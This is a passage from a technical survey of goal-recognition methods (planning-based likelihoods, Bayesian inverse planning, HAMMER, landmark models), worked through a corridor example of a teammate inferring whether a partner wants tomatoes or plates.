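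Finding optimal plans is slow. When the agent was spelling one of about 20 words, the exact test took 20 to 24 minutes per problem on average. Ramírez and Geffner also tried a shortcut that estimates plans without searching, by ignoring the facts that actions make false. It took less than half a second, and the goals it accepted overlapped with the exact set by 74 to 94 per cent, depending on how many actions the observer had seen. On a navigation task, the overlap was 93 per cent when the observer saw a tenth of the actions, and complete when it saw 30 per cent or more.

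The test has two weaknesses that more computing power wouldn't fix. It doesn't rank the goals that pass, and it rejects the true goal if the agent takes even one unnecessary step, as people often do.

### From costs to probabilities

In 2010 Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the test with a likelihood. Suppose that an agent with goal $g$ follows a plan π with a probability that falls exponentially with the plan's cost $c(\pi)$:

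$$P(\pi \mid g) \propto e^{-\beta c(\pi)}$$

The positive number β determines how strongly the agent prefers cheap plans. If β is 1, each extra unit of cost makes a plan less probable by a factor of about 2.7. The probability of the observed actions $o$ is then the sum of the probabilities of all the plans for $g$ that contain them:

$$P(o \mid g) = \sum_{\pi \text{ complies with } o} P(\pi \mid g)$$

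There may be a huge number of such plans. Ramírez and Geffner therefore keep only the largest term in the sum, which belongs to the cheapest complying plan. They do the same for the plans that don't comply. Let $c(g,o)$ be the cost of the cheapest plan for $g$ that complies with the observations and $c(g,\neg o)$ the cost of the cheapest one that doesn't. An agent either complies or doesn't, so the two probabilities must add up to 1. Dividing by their sum gives

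$$P(o \mid g) = \frac{e^{-\beta c(g,o)}}{e^{-\beta c(g,o)} + e^{-\beta c(g,\neg o)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta \Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = c(g,o) - c(g,\neg o)$$

Two planner calls per goal are therefore enough, one to find the optimal plan in which the last artificial fact is true and one to find the optimal plan in which it is false. An ordinary planner can do both without modification. With 20 candidate goals, the observer solves 40 planning problems, then combines the resulting likelihoods with the priors using Bayes' rule.

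If complying and not complying cost the same, Δ is 0 and the likelihood is 0.5. The likelihood falls towards 0 as the cost of complying rises relative to the cost of not complying. If every plan for the goal contains the observed actions, not complying is impossible, so its cost is infinite and the likelihood is 1.

Ramírez and Geffner illustrate the formula with a "Noisy Walk" on an 11 by 11 grid. An agent starts in the middle of the bottom row and may be heading for any of six goals, A to F. A horizontal or vertical move costs 1 and a diagonal move costs √2. The agent wanders enough that its path fits no optimal plan for any goal, so the 2009 test would reject all six.

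After six steps, the cheapest way to reach A while complying with the observed path costs 7 + 3√2, or about 11.24. The cheapest way that doesn't comply costs 1 + 5√2, or about 8.07. The difference is 6 − 2√2, about 3.17. For C the difference is only 2(√2 − 1), about 0.83. With β = 1, the likelihoods are

$$P(o \mid A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{3.17}} \approx 0.04, \qquad P(o \mid C) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.83}} \approx 0.30$$

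Both likelihoods are below 0.5, because the agent's path is a poor way of reaching either goal. But Bayes' rule depends on their ratio, and with equal priors, C is between seven and eight times as probable as A. The leading goals are A, B and C until step 3, C and D after step 7, and only E after step 11, which is where the agent ends up.

### Why the formula looks at plans that don't comply

A simpler comparison, between the optimal complying plan and the optimal plan of any kind, can fail to separate goals. Ramírez and Geffner had suggested it at the end of the 2009 paper, but their later paper gives an example where it fails. An agent that can't move diagonally takes one step up. Goal M is straight above the starting cell, L is above and to the left, and R is above and to the right. The step is on a shortest route to each goal, so complying adds no steps for any of them, and the comparison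 gives the same result for all three.

An agent that wants M has to start by going up, or its path will be two moves longer. An agent that wants L or R can start with a sideways move without lengthening its path. Δ is therefore −2 for M and 0 for the others. With β = 1, the likelihoods are 0.88 for M and 0.5 each for L and R. With equal priors, the posteriors are 0.47 for M and 0.27 each for L and R. This seems right, since going up is the only efficient first move toward M but just one of the efficient first moves toward L or R.

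The formula uses only the lowest-cost plan of each kind, so it ignores how many plans share that cost. In the same example, suppose L is three rows up and one column to the left. Three of the four shortest routes to it begin with a step up. If the agent picks one of the four at random, the likelihood of the step is 0.75, but the formula gives 0.5, which makes M's lead over L too large. Ramírez and Geffner describe a case with the opposite error, in which only one of four plans of equal cost complies. The likelihood should be 0.25, but the formula again gives 0.5.

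They consider the approximation reasonable when low-cost plans are much more probable than high-cost ones, and when the best complying plan and the best non-complying plan are each unique or have different costs. A task with a few distinct recipes may meet these conditions, but crossing an open floor by one of dozens of equally short routes doesn't.

### How well it worked, and how long it took

Ramírez and Geffner tested the formula in six domains, using an optimal planner and LAMA, a faster planner that doesn't guarantee an optimal plan. The table gives LAMA's results in greedy mode, in which it stops at the first plan it finds. Accuracy is the share of problems in which the true goal was among the most probable goals. In each pair of accuracies, the first is for observers who saw 10 per cent of the agent's actions and the second is for those who saw 50 per cent. The times are averages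 per problem at 50 per cent.

| Task | Average number of goals | Accuracy, optimal planner | Time | Accuracy, greedy planner | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling a word with blocks | 20 | 100% / 100% | 1,423 s | 0% / 54% | 53 s |
| Carrying keys through a grid | 7.5 | 75% / 100% | 203 s | 75% / 100% | 9.2 s |
| Attacking computer servers | 15 | 100% / 100% | 104 s | 100% / 100% | 4.4 s |
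| Delivering packages | 10 | 90% / 100% | 813 s | 60% / 100% | 5.4 s |
| Activities on a campus | 2 | 93% / 100% | 1.1 s | 67% / 80% | 0.8 s |
| Preparing a meal | 3 | 88% / 100% | 219 s | 88% / 100% | 0.7 s |

The accuracy figures are generous because a tie for first place counts as a success. In the word task, an observer who had seen 10 per cent of the actions found an average of six of the 20 words tied for first. Narrowing the list to six is useful, but a teammate who had to act on it would still need to choose among them.

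The greedy planner failed badly on the same task, presumably because the formula depends on the difference between two costs, and a planner that stops at its first plan can easily get either cost wrong by more than that difference. When Ramírez and Geffner let LAMA keep improving its plans for up to 240 seconds per problem, it matched the optimal planner's accuracy everywhere except in the word task at 10 per cent, where it reached 75 per cent. Four minutes is too long for a helper in a kitchen, but the greedy planner did just as well in the kitchen task in less than a second. These times are from a 2010 paper, so they are a better guide to the planners' relative speed than to what is feasible now.

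A bigger reservation about the test is that a program generated all the behaviour, by sampling actions from optimal plans in the first four domains and from somewhat worse plans in the last two. The agents therefore acted much as the formula assumes. Han and Pereira's test used human Linux users, so the accuracy figures from the two tests aren't comparable.

The server domain shows a clear advantage of a planner over a plan library. A hacker may want to break into one server, steal data from another and vandalise a third, and the candidate goals include combinations of up to three attacks. A library would need plans for these combinations, which can't always be made by joining the separate plans. For example, somebody who wants both coffee and cereal may get the milk for both in one trip to the fridge. A planner needs only the combined goal, and finds the steps that the plans can share.

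### Evaluating each action as it happens

The 2010 formula treats the observed actions as a single block, which a plan either contains or doesn't. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* presents Bayesian inverse planning, which instead evaluates each action in the situation where the agent took it. It models the task as a Markov decision process, so actions may have uncertain effects.

For every goal $g$, a planner first computes the value $Q_g(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. This is minus the expected cost of taking that action and then continuing to the goal. A common way of computing these values is dynamic programming, which works backwards: the goal state costs nothing more, a state next to it costs one step, and so on. The observer then assumes that the agent follows a Boltzmann policy, in which better actions are exponentially more probable:

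$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_g(s,a')}}$$

If β is large, the agent almost always takes the best action. If β is 0, it chooses at random. The likelihood of a whole sequence of actions is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

$$P(o \mid g) = \prod_{t} P(a_t \mid s_t, g)$$

When actions have uncertain effects, each factor should also include the probability of the state that followed. That probability is the same for every goal, so it cancels in Bayes' rule.

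For the partner in cell 3 of the corridor, fetching the tomatoes takes three steps if the first is to the left and five if it is to the right, so $Q$(3, left) = −3 and $Q$(3, right) = −5. With β = 1,

$$P(\text{left} \mid \text{tomato}) = \frac{e^{-3}}{e^{-3} + e^{-5}} \approx 0.88$$

By symmetry, P(left | plate) is about 0.12. With equal priors, the posterior for the tomatoes after one step left is therefore 0.88.

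In cell 2 the remaining distances are different, but going left still makes the route to the tomatoes two steps shorter than going right, and the route to the plates two steps longer. The probabilities are therefore the same, and a second step left raises the posterior for the tomatoes to 0.98. The stored table gave 0.90 after the first step and 0.988 after the second, so the planner gets similar results without any recorded trips.

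The two would agree exactly if β were about 1.1. The map doesn't determine β, so the designer has to guess it or fit it to behaviour, and a bad choice can make the observer far too confident or too hesitant.

The 2010 formula gives almost the same answer here. Every plan for the tomatoes includes a step left from cell 3, so the likelihood under that goal is 1. For the plates, the shortest plan that includes this step takes five steps, compared with three for the shortest plan without it, so the likelihood is 0.12. The posterior for the tomatoes is therefore 0.89, and it rises to 0.98 after a second step left.

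The choice between the two methods depends more on the task than on differences in their answers. Inverse planning needs a value for every state, action and goal, and as Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum formulated it, the observer must see every action. Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method allows for unobserved actions, but it requires actions to have deterministic effects and the starting situation to be fully known. They expected it to handle large tasks better because the planner explores only what it needs to find a plan.

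### Agents who don't know everything

Both methods assume that the agent knows the state of the world, but real agents often have to look for things. *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2011) extended recognition to partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the agent acts on beliefs about the state and updates them as it learns more.

In their example, a man is looking for item A, item B or both in three drawers. He believes that A is in drawer 1 with probability 0.6 and in drawer 2 with probability 0.4. For B, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for drawers 1, 2 and 3. When he opens the right drawer, he overlooks the item one time in five. An observer sees him open drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again. This makes sense if he wants A, because he would start with drawer 1, try drawer 2 when he doesn't find A, and then check whether he missed it the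 first time. The last move would look pointless to an observer who ignored his beliefs. The posterior probability that he wants only A rises from 0.4 to 0.53, while the probability that he wants only B falls from 0.4 to 0.31 and that he wants both falls from 0.2 to 0.16.

The observer estimates these likelihoods by simulation. For each goal, a planner computes the values of actions under different beliefs. The program then simulates the man's search thousands of times, drawing each action from the Boltzmann policy. The likelihood is the share of simulated searches that contain the observed actions in the same order. Since the simulated searches are complete, it doesn't matter if the observer missed some of the man's moves.

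With 10,000 simulated runs per goal, the method identified the right goal in 77 per cent of the drawer problems when the observer saw 30 per cent of the actions, and in 93 per cent when it saw 70 per cent. In a kitchen with five possible dishes, the figures were 73 and 95 per cent. Again the test behaviour came from the same model that the recogniser used. The observer must also know what the agent initially believes, or at least have a list of possible beliefs with their probabilities. Ramírez and Geffner left open what happens when the agent's model of the task differs from the observer's.

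### Do people infer goals this way?

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum were mainly interested in how people understand actions. In the first experiment in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, 16 people watched animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. They were told that the dot was an intelligent alien. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

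A wall stood in the way, and in some mazes it had a gap. When the dot went round a solid wall, people thought A and B were about equally likely. When it took the same path round a wall with a gap, they thought B was much less likely, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. The inverse planning model made the same distinction, because its planner takes the gap into account when it works out how to reach B. An observer that looked only at the dot's path would have had no reason to treat the two mazes differently.

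The researchers compared several versions of the model. In the simplest, the dot has one fixed goal, and the model's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.82. A version that allowed the dot to change its goal reached 0.97, and one that allowed a subgoal on the way reached 0.93. A simple heuristic, which assumes that the dot's goal is whatever it has just moved towards, reached 0.96. So the dot's last few steps were enough to predict most of the ratings. The heuristic failed where those steps were ambiguous but the earlier path wasn't. After the dot had gone round a wall with a gap, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the heuristic rated them equally likely.

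The fixed-goal model fitted best with β = 0.5, and the changing-goal model with β = 2. If a model doesn't allow the goal to change, a turn can only be a careless step, so every step has to count as weaker evidence of the goal. A low β can therefore be a sign that the designer has left out a goal the agent has.

A third experiment reversed the ranking of the models. People saw a dot reach the same destination from several starting points, and then predicted its path from a new one. If the dot had repeatedly gone out of its way to pass through the same spot, they expected it to do so again. The subgoal model correlated with their predictions at 0.96, the changing-goal model at 0.54, and the fixed-goal model not at all. All these models share the same kind of planner and differ in the goals they allow, so a good planner doesn't make up for a poor list of goals. The correlations measure agreement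 with human observers, whose judgements may differ from the agent's actual goals.

### Using one's own controls

The researchers point out two ways to interpret these results. People may have a theory of how rational agents act, or they may imagine being in the other agent's position and plan what they would do. The model is compatible with both. The HAMMER architecture for robots is an explicit attempt to build the second kind of observer. *Hierarchical attentive multiple models for execution and recognition of actions* (Demiris and Khadhouri, 2006) describes how a robot can use the same control systems to carry out an action and to recognise it when somebody else does it.

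HAMMER consists of many pairs of models, each with an inverse model and a forward model. The inverse model, essentially a controller, takes the current state, and sometimes a target, and produces the motor commands for an action such as picking up an object. The forward model takes the state and the commands and predicts the next state. When the robot acts, the commands go to its motors.

When the robot in Demiris and Dearden's *From motor babbling to hierarchical learning by imitation* watches a person, it feeds the person's state into all its inverse models at once, as though it were in the person's place. Each inverse model produces the commands it would use in that state, but the robot blocks them from reaching its motors. The forward models use the commands to predict the person's next state. At the next moment, the robot compares each prediction with what the person did, raises its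 confidence in the pairs of inverse and forward models that predicted well, and lowers it in the others. At the end of the demonstration, or earlier if necessary, it chooses the pair with the highest confidence.

In the corridor, suppose a robot has one controller for fetching tomatoes and another for fetching plates. When its partner is in cell 3, the tomato controller would predict a move to cell 2 and the plate controller a move to cell 4. If the partner moves to cell 2, the robot's confidence in the tomato controller goes up. This resembles a Bayesian update, but the confidence values aren't probabilities. They all start at zero, so nothing corresponds to a prior. A robot that knows the soup lacks only tomatoes would need some other way to use that fact.

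Sequences of actions cause a further difficulty. If a person reaches for a cup and then grasps it, the grasping model's confidence has already fallen by the time the grasp begins, because the model failed to predict the reach. The robot therefore has to restart its models at some point. Demiris and Dearden report that waiting until all the models had reached their goals and then restarting them together worked best.

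Running every model on everything in the camera's view would also be wasteful. A model for reaching towards an orange needs the positions of the hand and the orange, but not the soda can beside it. In HAMMER, each inverse model requests the information it needs, and the robot can prioritise requests from the models it has most confidence in. Demiris and Khadhouri found that directing attention this way improved performance significantly.

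They wrote the models for that experiment by hand, including forward models that made simple predictions, such as whether the hand would be nearer to or farther from an object. But a robot can learn its forward models. In an experiment by Demiris and Dearden, a robot sent random commands to its gripper and watched the result through a camera, much as babies wave their arms. It learned that a command affected the gripper's speed after about 200 milliseconds. It could then run the learned model backwards to find the commands that would best reproduce the movement of a person's waving hands.

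The robot's learned forward model was a Bayesian network, with probabilities estimated from experience. HAMMER is still not descriptive in the sense used here, because those probabilities are about how the robot's own gripper responds to commands. The robot still has to generate the behaviour for each action before it can recognise that action in someone else.

Learned models, unlike hand-written ones, may not correspond to actions that a person can name, which makes recognition harder to test. In the student project *Hierarchical Attentive Multiple Models for Execution and Recognition of Actions through Training*, Cannon and Abel had a simulated robot learn its inverse and forward models by playing with a coloured puck. The robot then did fairly well at imitating another robot that approached the puck. But its models didn't correspond to nameable actions such as "pick up the orange", so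 Cannon and Abel couldn't test recognition by checking which model had won. They compared the robots' paths instead.

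## Does collaboration need a generative model?

In the corridor, the stored table and the planner give such similar answers that a teammate would act the same way using either one. So if collaboration needs a generative model, the reason must be that the two disagree in other situations, or that one takes less work to build.

### The tomatoes and the plates change places

After the overnight swap, the partner steps left from cell 3. The table still assigns the tomatoes a probability of 0.90. The planner assigns the plates 0.88, because its map now has the plates three steps to the left. Further observation makes the table's prediction worse, and after a second step left it assigns the tomatoes 0.988.

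A teammate that fetches whatever the partner isn't fetching would now set off for the plates, where the partner is also going. A teammate that acted after one step duplicated the partner's work about one time in ten in the old layout, but does so about nine times in ten in the new layout if it still uses the old table.

The table will slowly recover if the observer keeps counting. It contains a hundred trips for tomatoes, ninety of which began with a step left. If nine in ten of the new trips begin with a step right, the observer needs another hundred tomato trips before P(left | tomato) falls to 0.5, and another hundred trips for plates. Until then, a step left counts as evidence for the wrong goal. Somebody also has to tell the observer what each trip was for. The planner would make the same mistake, though, if it used yesterday's map.

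### The observer closes a gate

In a team, the surroundings often change because of what the observer did. Suppose the tomatoes are back in cell 0 and the plates in cell 6. The teammate now closes a gate between cells 1 and 2 that opens only when somebody reaches a button in cell 6.

A partner in cell 3 who wants the tomatoes must walk right to the button and then back, which takes nine steps, or eleven if the first step is left. A partner who wants the plates needs three steps, or five if the first step is left. Starting right saves two steps in both cases, so with β = 1 a step right has a likelihood of 0.88 under both goals, and the planner's posterior stays at 0.5. The table doesn't account for gates and gives the plates a probability of 0.90.

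| Situation | Partner's step | Stored table | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout | left | tomatoes 0.90 | tomatoes 0.88 |
| Tomatoes and plates swapped | left | tomatoes 0.90 | plates 0.88 |
| Original layout, gate closed | right | plates 0.90 | 0.50 each |

By the time the partner reaches cell 6, the table assigns the plates a probability of 0.999. If the partner then turns back empty-handed, an observer with a planner can infer at once that the tomatoes were the goal, because someone who wanted the plates would have stopped there. The table doesn't favour the tomatoes until the partner has taken four steps back.

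The planner's answer is correct only if the partner knows about the gate. A partner who hasn't noticed it will still set off left for the tomatoes, so a step to the right is good evidence that they want the plates. The old table is then correct by luck, and the planner's answer is needlessly uncertain. An observer can allow for this by planning from the partner's beliefs, as in the drawer example.

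An observer's own actions can also make the evidence harder to interpret. Goldman, Geib and Miller (1999), in *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, wanted a system that would help people carry out emergency procedures in industrial plants and might perform some of the steps itself. No plan recogniser they knew of handled the system's own actions properly, so they modelled how a person carries out plans. The person first chooses one or more plans from a library, then repeatedly picks a step at random from those whose prerequisites are finished. The recogniser works backwards from the observed steps to the plans that could have produced them.

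Their example uses letters for the actions, but it also works for Alice's breakfast. Suppose coffee and juice both begin with opening the cupboard. Coffee then requires grinding beans and then filling a mug, while juice requires pressing oranges. When Alice opens the cupboard, she may want only coffee, only juice or both. If these are equally likely, the probability that she wants coffee is 0.67, and so is the probability that she wants juice. If she then grinds the beans, she must want coffee. The probability that she wants juice falls to 0.33, because someone who wanted both might have pressed the oranges first.

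If the robot grinds the beans, the probability that Alice wants coffee stays at 0.67, because the robot's action isn't evidence of what she wants. But Alice can now fill the mug, and the probability that she does so next is 0.5.

The method comes from Judea Pearl's work on interventions. When the system performs an action itself, it cuts the arrows that lead into that action and keeps those that lead out. This is an operation on a Bayesian network, so to avoid mistaking its own actions for evidence, an observer needs a network that records who did what, but not a planner.

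The same model can also use what a person hasn't done as evidence. An astronaut who opens a panel and starts a generator may want more power, but the same steps also begin a procedure for raising the oxygen level, which ends with starting an oxygen generator. After these steps, each goal has a probability of 0.64. If the astronaut then checks the temperature and adjusts the thermostat, power rises to 0.83 and oxygen falls to 0.31, because the astronaut could have started the oxygen generator on either of those turns but didn't. The naive Bayes formula has no factor for an overdue action.

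Goldman and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't represent the state of the world, so it can't represent how actions change that state. In the model, closing a gate wouldn't make any route longer, so the gate example is still a reason to use a planner. The robot's help doesn't change what Alice wants either, although a real person in her place might settle for coffee because the beans are ready.

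### Plans that nobody has recorded

A plan library covers only the plans that somebody put into it. Ramírez and Geffner cite a result by Lekavý and Návrat that any library without loops can be converted into a description of actions for a planner, but not the other way round. They converted three of their test domains this way from other researchers' libraries.

Libraries also have trouble with combined goals, as the server attacks showed. Suppose the partner in the corridor is equally likely to want the tomatoes alone, the plates alone or both. Fetching both takes nine steps whichever end the partner visits first, so a partner who wants both is equally likely to start in either direction. After a step left, the planner assigns a probability of 0.59 to the tomatoes alone, 0.33 to both and 0.08 to the plates alone.

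An observer with separate records for tomatoes and plates has no entry for "both". It could average the two rows of its table, which would give a step left a probability of 0.5 in every cell. That is correct in cell 3 but wrong in cell 2, where the planner gives a second step left a probability of 0.88 because a partner who has started towards the tomatoes should finish that part of the trip first.

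Goldman and colleagues' library-based recogniser allows a person to follow several plans at once and lets one action serve two of them. It can represent an astronaut starting the generator for both power and oxygen, but only if someone has entered that action under both plans in the library.

Planning for combinations also takes more computation. Ten items give 175 combinations of up to three, and at two planner calls each, the observer has 350 problems to solve. Ramírez and Geffner also conceded that Bayesian networks extended over time can handle unreliable sensors, chance effects and incomplete information, which their 2010 method can't, but they doubted that such networks would work well for long plans.

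### The work of building a model

Zhang and colleagues object on more practical grounds that Bayesian networks take a lot of effort to build and that there is no clear way to compare them across agents. Plan libraries are also hard to build. According to *Leveraging Planning Landmarks for Hybrid Online Goal Recognition* (2023), writing a complete library by hand is infeasible in large domains.

But somebody has to build the planner's model too. *General Dynamic Goal Recognition* (Elhadad and Mirsky, 2025) lists the need for detailed knowledge of the domain, often from experts, as a weakness of planning-based methods. *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues, 2023) used a kitchen model with 3,411 actions and 1,627 true-or-false facts for ten dishes. The planner does save effort on each new goal. If somebody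 puts salt in cell 5 of the corridor, the planner needs one more entry on its map, while the table needs another hundred trips.

The complaint about comparing agents is weaker. To find out whether two partners want the same thing, an observer can compare the posteriors instead of the partners' networks, as long as both posteriors cover the same list of goals. If one partner has a probability of 0.90 for the tomatoes and another has 0.85, they are probably after the same thing, whether the numbers came from tables or from a planner.

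### A bigger table

A defender of Bayesian networks could reply that the table in the corridor example failed because it had too few variables. Pynadath and Wellman's traffic network already accounts for the cars around a driver. A designer could likewise add the layout and the partner's position as parents of the partner's step, so that the table would have separate entries for the morning after the swap.

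This works, but the table grows quickly. The tomatoes can be in any of seven cells and the plates in any of the other six, which makes 42 layouts. With seven positions and two goals, the table has 42 × 7 × 2 = 588 entries, though a few are unnecessary because a partner already at the tomatoes has no step to take. A hundred trips for each goal in each layout would total 8,400.

Gates make the table much larger. Suppose a layout can have at most one gate, at any of the six boundaries between cells, with its button in any of the seven cells. That gives 43 possibilities, including no gate, and the table grows to 25,284 entries. If the teammate's position also matters, it grows to 176,988. The planner's model grows by a few facts with each addition, and the planner computes answers only for the current layout.

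Pynadath and Wellman faced the same growth. Their network has eight true-or-false variables for the spaces around a car, which make 256 combinations without counting lane or speed. They kept the tables manageable by connecting each of the driver's choices only to the parts of the situation that affect it, but left open whether the approach would scale up.

A better choice of variables can shrink the table. The designer could replace the layout and the position with a single parent variable that records whether the goal is to the partner's left or right. The table then needs only two numbers, 0.9 for a step towards the goal and 0.1 for a step away from it, and the network handles the swap immediately. But when the gate is closed, the partner has to go right to reach the tomatoes on the left. The variable would then have to record the direction of the shortest route, and computing that direction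 requires a small planner inside the network.

So collaboration requires likelihoods that change with the situation, but a planner doesn't have to compute them while the partner is moving. If only a few situations can arise, a designer can record people in each one, or run a planner beforehand and store the results. The case for computing the likelihoods during the task is strong when there are too many situations to list, which tends to happen when a teammate moves things around.

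Some learned recognisers also reduce the work needed when goals change. Elhadad and Mirsky point out that planners have to run again for each new set of goals, and methods that learn a separate policy for each goal have to train again. They instead trained a single policy that takes the goal as an input. In a simulated maze with four rooms, this took about two million updates, after which the policy could head for any point without further training. A policy for a single point needed at most about 300,000 updates in one run, but in another it had not converged after two million. Even if every separate run went well, training policies for about seven goals would take as many updates as training the shared policy. These preliminary results cover training time and how well the policies reach their goals, but not how accurately an observer recognises a goal.

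In the corridor, a policy of this kind would still work after the swap, because "go to cell 0" means the same whatever is in cell 0. It would not work with the gate unless it had been trained with gates. Elhadad and Mirsky describe the broader problem, in which the surroundings change as well as the goals, but their experiments stay within one maze.

*GRAML* (2025) describes a recogniser that needs only one example of how to reach a new goal. During training, a neural network learns to turn sequences of actions into points, so that sequences leading to the same goal end up close together. When a new goal appears, an expert supplies an example sequence, or the system generates one. The recogniser compares the partner's actions with the examples and picks the goal whose example is closest. After the swap, it could need one new trip for each goal instead of a hundred, if what the network had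 learned about distances still held.

### The landmark model

Zhang and colleagues tested their alternative against a Bayesian network. Their alternative begins with a behaviour tree, which shows the ways an agent's plan may unfold. The root is the starting state, each branch is an action leading to a possible next state, and each path ends in a goal or in failure. Someone who knows the task marks certain states as landmarks, such as a waypoint in a hallway that an agent passes only on its way to certain rooms. The model drops the other states and keeps the actions that lead from one landmark to the next.

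Different paths to a landmark may include different detours, so a refined version keeps only the longest sequence of actions that two paths share in the same order, though not necessarily consecutively. If one path to the tomatoes is "left, left, left" and another is "right, left, left, left, left", the longest common sequence is "left, left, left", which omits the detour.

If $o_i$ is the observed behaviour of agent $i$ and $c_m$ is the stored sequence for landmark $L_m$, the scaled overlap is

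$$P_i(L_m) = \frac{\mathrm{Sim}(o_i, c_m)}{\sum_{k} \mathrm{Sim}(o_i, c_k)}$$

These numbers aren't posteriors, because the formula has no prior and the overlap isn't a likelihood. They give each agent a profile, and the method groups agents with similar profiles. It measures the difference between two profiles by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(P_i \,\|\, P_j) = \sum_{m} P_i(L_m) \log \frac{P_i(L_m)}{P_j(L_m)}$$

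The divergence is 0 if the profiles are identical and grows as they become more different. With two landmarks, an agent whose profile is (0.8, 0.2) has a divergence of about 0.03 from one with (0.7, 0.3), and about 1.36 from one with (0.1, 0.9). A clustering algorithm chooses some agents as centres and assigns every other agent to the nearest centre. It then averages the profiles in each group to get new centres, and repeats the assignment and averaging until the groups stop changing. Agents in the same group count as sharing an intention. The number of groups has to be about right, because a wrong number made recognition slower and less accurate in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

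### Tileworld and the office building

Most of the tests took place in Tileworld, a grid of 100 by 100 cells with tiles, holes and obstacles. An agent scores 10 points for carrying a tile to a hole. Some tiles are too heavy for one agent, so at least two have to move them together and share the points. Zhang and colleagues averaged their results over about 200 runs.

The first experiment compared agents that worked alone with agents that used the landmark model to find partners. The agents with partners scored higher, both in a team of four and with up to 25 agents. This is weak evidence for intention recognition, because agents that work alone can't move the heavy tiles. A comparison with agents that teamed up at random, or that told each other their intentions, would have separated the benefit of recognition from that of having a partner.

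The comparison with a Bayesian network used up to 80 agents and five rules for forming teams, ranging from fixed pairs to a mixture of fixed and open groups. Under every rule, agents with the landmark model scored higher and reached their scores faster. Most of the gaps grew towards the end, when few of the remaining tiles were light enough for one agent.

The network was at a disadvantage. It was a method for recognising a single agent's intentions, and Zhang and colleagues adapted it by building a separate network for every agent. They trained the networks on data from their own simulation and admit that the result may not have been good enough to predict intentions. The landmark model came from the same sort of behaviour trees that the agents were executing, so it contained much more direct information about their plans. A team's points also depended on more than how often its members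 recognised each other's intentions.

A second test, by Zhang and colleagues, measured recognition itself in a simulated crowd entering a virtual copy of a building at Teesside University. Each simulated person headed for the lift or the stairs, partly by following what others seemed to intend. The paper reports that the landmark model outperformed the network in both accuracy and speed, but it also describes their accuracy as similar, so the advantage in speed is clearer. The test used mostly short plans because the networks couldn't handle long ones in such a large state space.

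Even if the landmark model won decisively, we would learn little about planners, because it is a stored model too. It would fail both tests in the corridor until the agents had learned new plans. Zhang and colleagues published a revised version of the paper in *Information Sciences* in 2023, with some changes to the list of authors. This version still contrasts a "prescriptive" model with "descriptive" Bayesian networks. Its abstract emphasises the importance of recognising common intentions and doesn't mention a result against a Bayesian network.

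### Planners and tables in a real kitchen

Wilken and colleagues ran a better test of stored against computed likelihoods. They began with an invented example in which a person fetches a beer, drinks it in front of the television, fetches and drinks another, and then walks to the toilet. The observer considers four possible goals: preparing a meal, watching television, taking a shower and using the toilet. The planning-based recogniser couldn't distinguish using the toilet from taking a shower until the fifth of the last six actions, when the person was already standing where the toilet is.

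Leaving out the 28 earlier actions, including all the drinking, didn't change when the recogniser found the answer. Drinking beer isn't a necessary step towards any of the four goals, so it counts equally against all of them. A stored model can record that people who have drunk beer tend to need the toilet. When Wilken and colleagues added one, with probabilities they wrote themselves, using the toilet became the top-ranked goal at the first of the six actions, with 0.32 against 0.29 for preparing a meal.

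They then used recordings of people cooking one of five dishes, which averaged from 58 actions for a sandwich to 111 for brownies. The stored model was naive Bayes, but instead of the actions it used facts about the current state, such as whether the cook is holding a cucumber. These facts came from the planner's description of the kitchen, so the stored model also benefited from the work of writing that description. Recognition counted as correct only if the true goal ranked first without a tie, which is stricter than Ramírez and Geffner's measure.

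Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method did badly here. Its accuracy fell once the observer had seen more than 20 per cent of the actions, because many of the planning problems became too hard to solve well, or at all, within 340 seconds. A variant called goal mirroring did much better. It plans from the state the person has reached and adds the cost of the actions already taken, rather than forcing those actions into a new plan. It then compares this total with the cost of an ordinary best plan, which it finds only once per goal. With five goals and a hundred actions, it has to solve 505 planning problems instead of 1,000.

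Naive Bayes was more accurate than goal mirroring for roughly the first 10 to 20 per cent of the actions, and less accurate after that. Early accuracy matters most to a teammate because there is still time to help. But the cooks all worked from the same five recipes, so the stored model was never tested on anything like the swap or the gate.

The two methods made different mistakes, so Wilken and colleagues combined them in a weighted average. Naive Bayes gets up to half of the weight at the start and less as the cook takes more actions. Its weight falls more slowly when it has learned from more recordings. With five recordings, it falls to a quarter after about 22 actions. Wilken and colleagues searched for the settings that performed best, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. The combination was about as good as the better of the two methods throughout. With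 three to seven recordings to learn from, it clearly beat both at times when the observer had seen between 3 and 30 per cent of the actions.

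## What if people do not act like planners?

A planner can compute the best way for an agent to reach a goal, but an observer needs to predict what the agent will actually do. The Boltzmann policy makes that prediction from the planner's output using a single parameter, β. This assumes that people make mistakes at random and make serious ones less often. If their mistakes follow a different pattern, an observer can infer the wrong goal even with a perfect planner.

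Even a random mistake can cause trouble. Suppose the tomatoes are in cell 0, the plates are in cell 6 and there is no gate. A partner in cell 3 wants the tomatoes but absent-mindedly steps right. With equal priors, the observer's posterior for the tomatoes is

$$P(\text{tomato} \mid \text{right}) = \frac{e^{-5\beta}}{e^{-3\beta} + e^{-5\beta}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2\beta}}$$

| β | Posterior for the tomatoes after one mistaken step right | Posterior after three steps left and no mistake |
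|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | above 0.9999 |

With β = 3, a teammate would be almost certain that the partner wanted the plates and would set off for the tomatoes at once. With β = 0.1, it would sensibly wait, but it would also be only 65 per cent sure that a partner who had made no mistake and was already standing at the tomatoes wanted them. If the partner notices the mistake and steps back, the posterior returns to 0.5 for any β, so the damage depends on what the teammate does before then.

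### Guessing β

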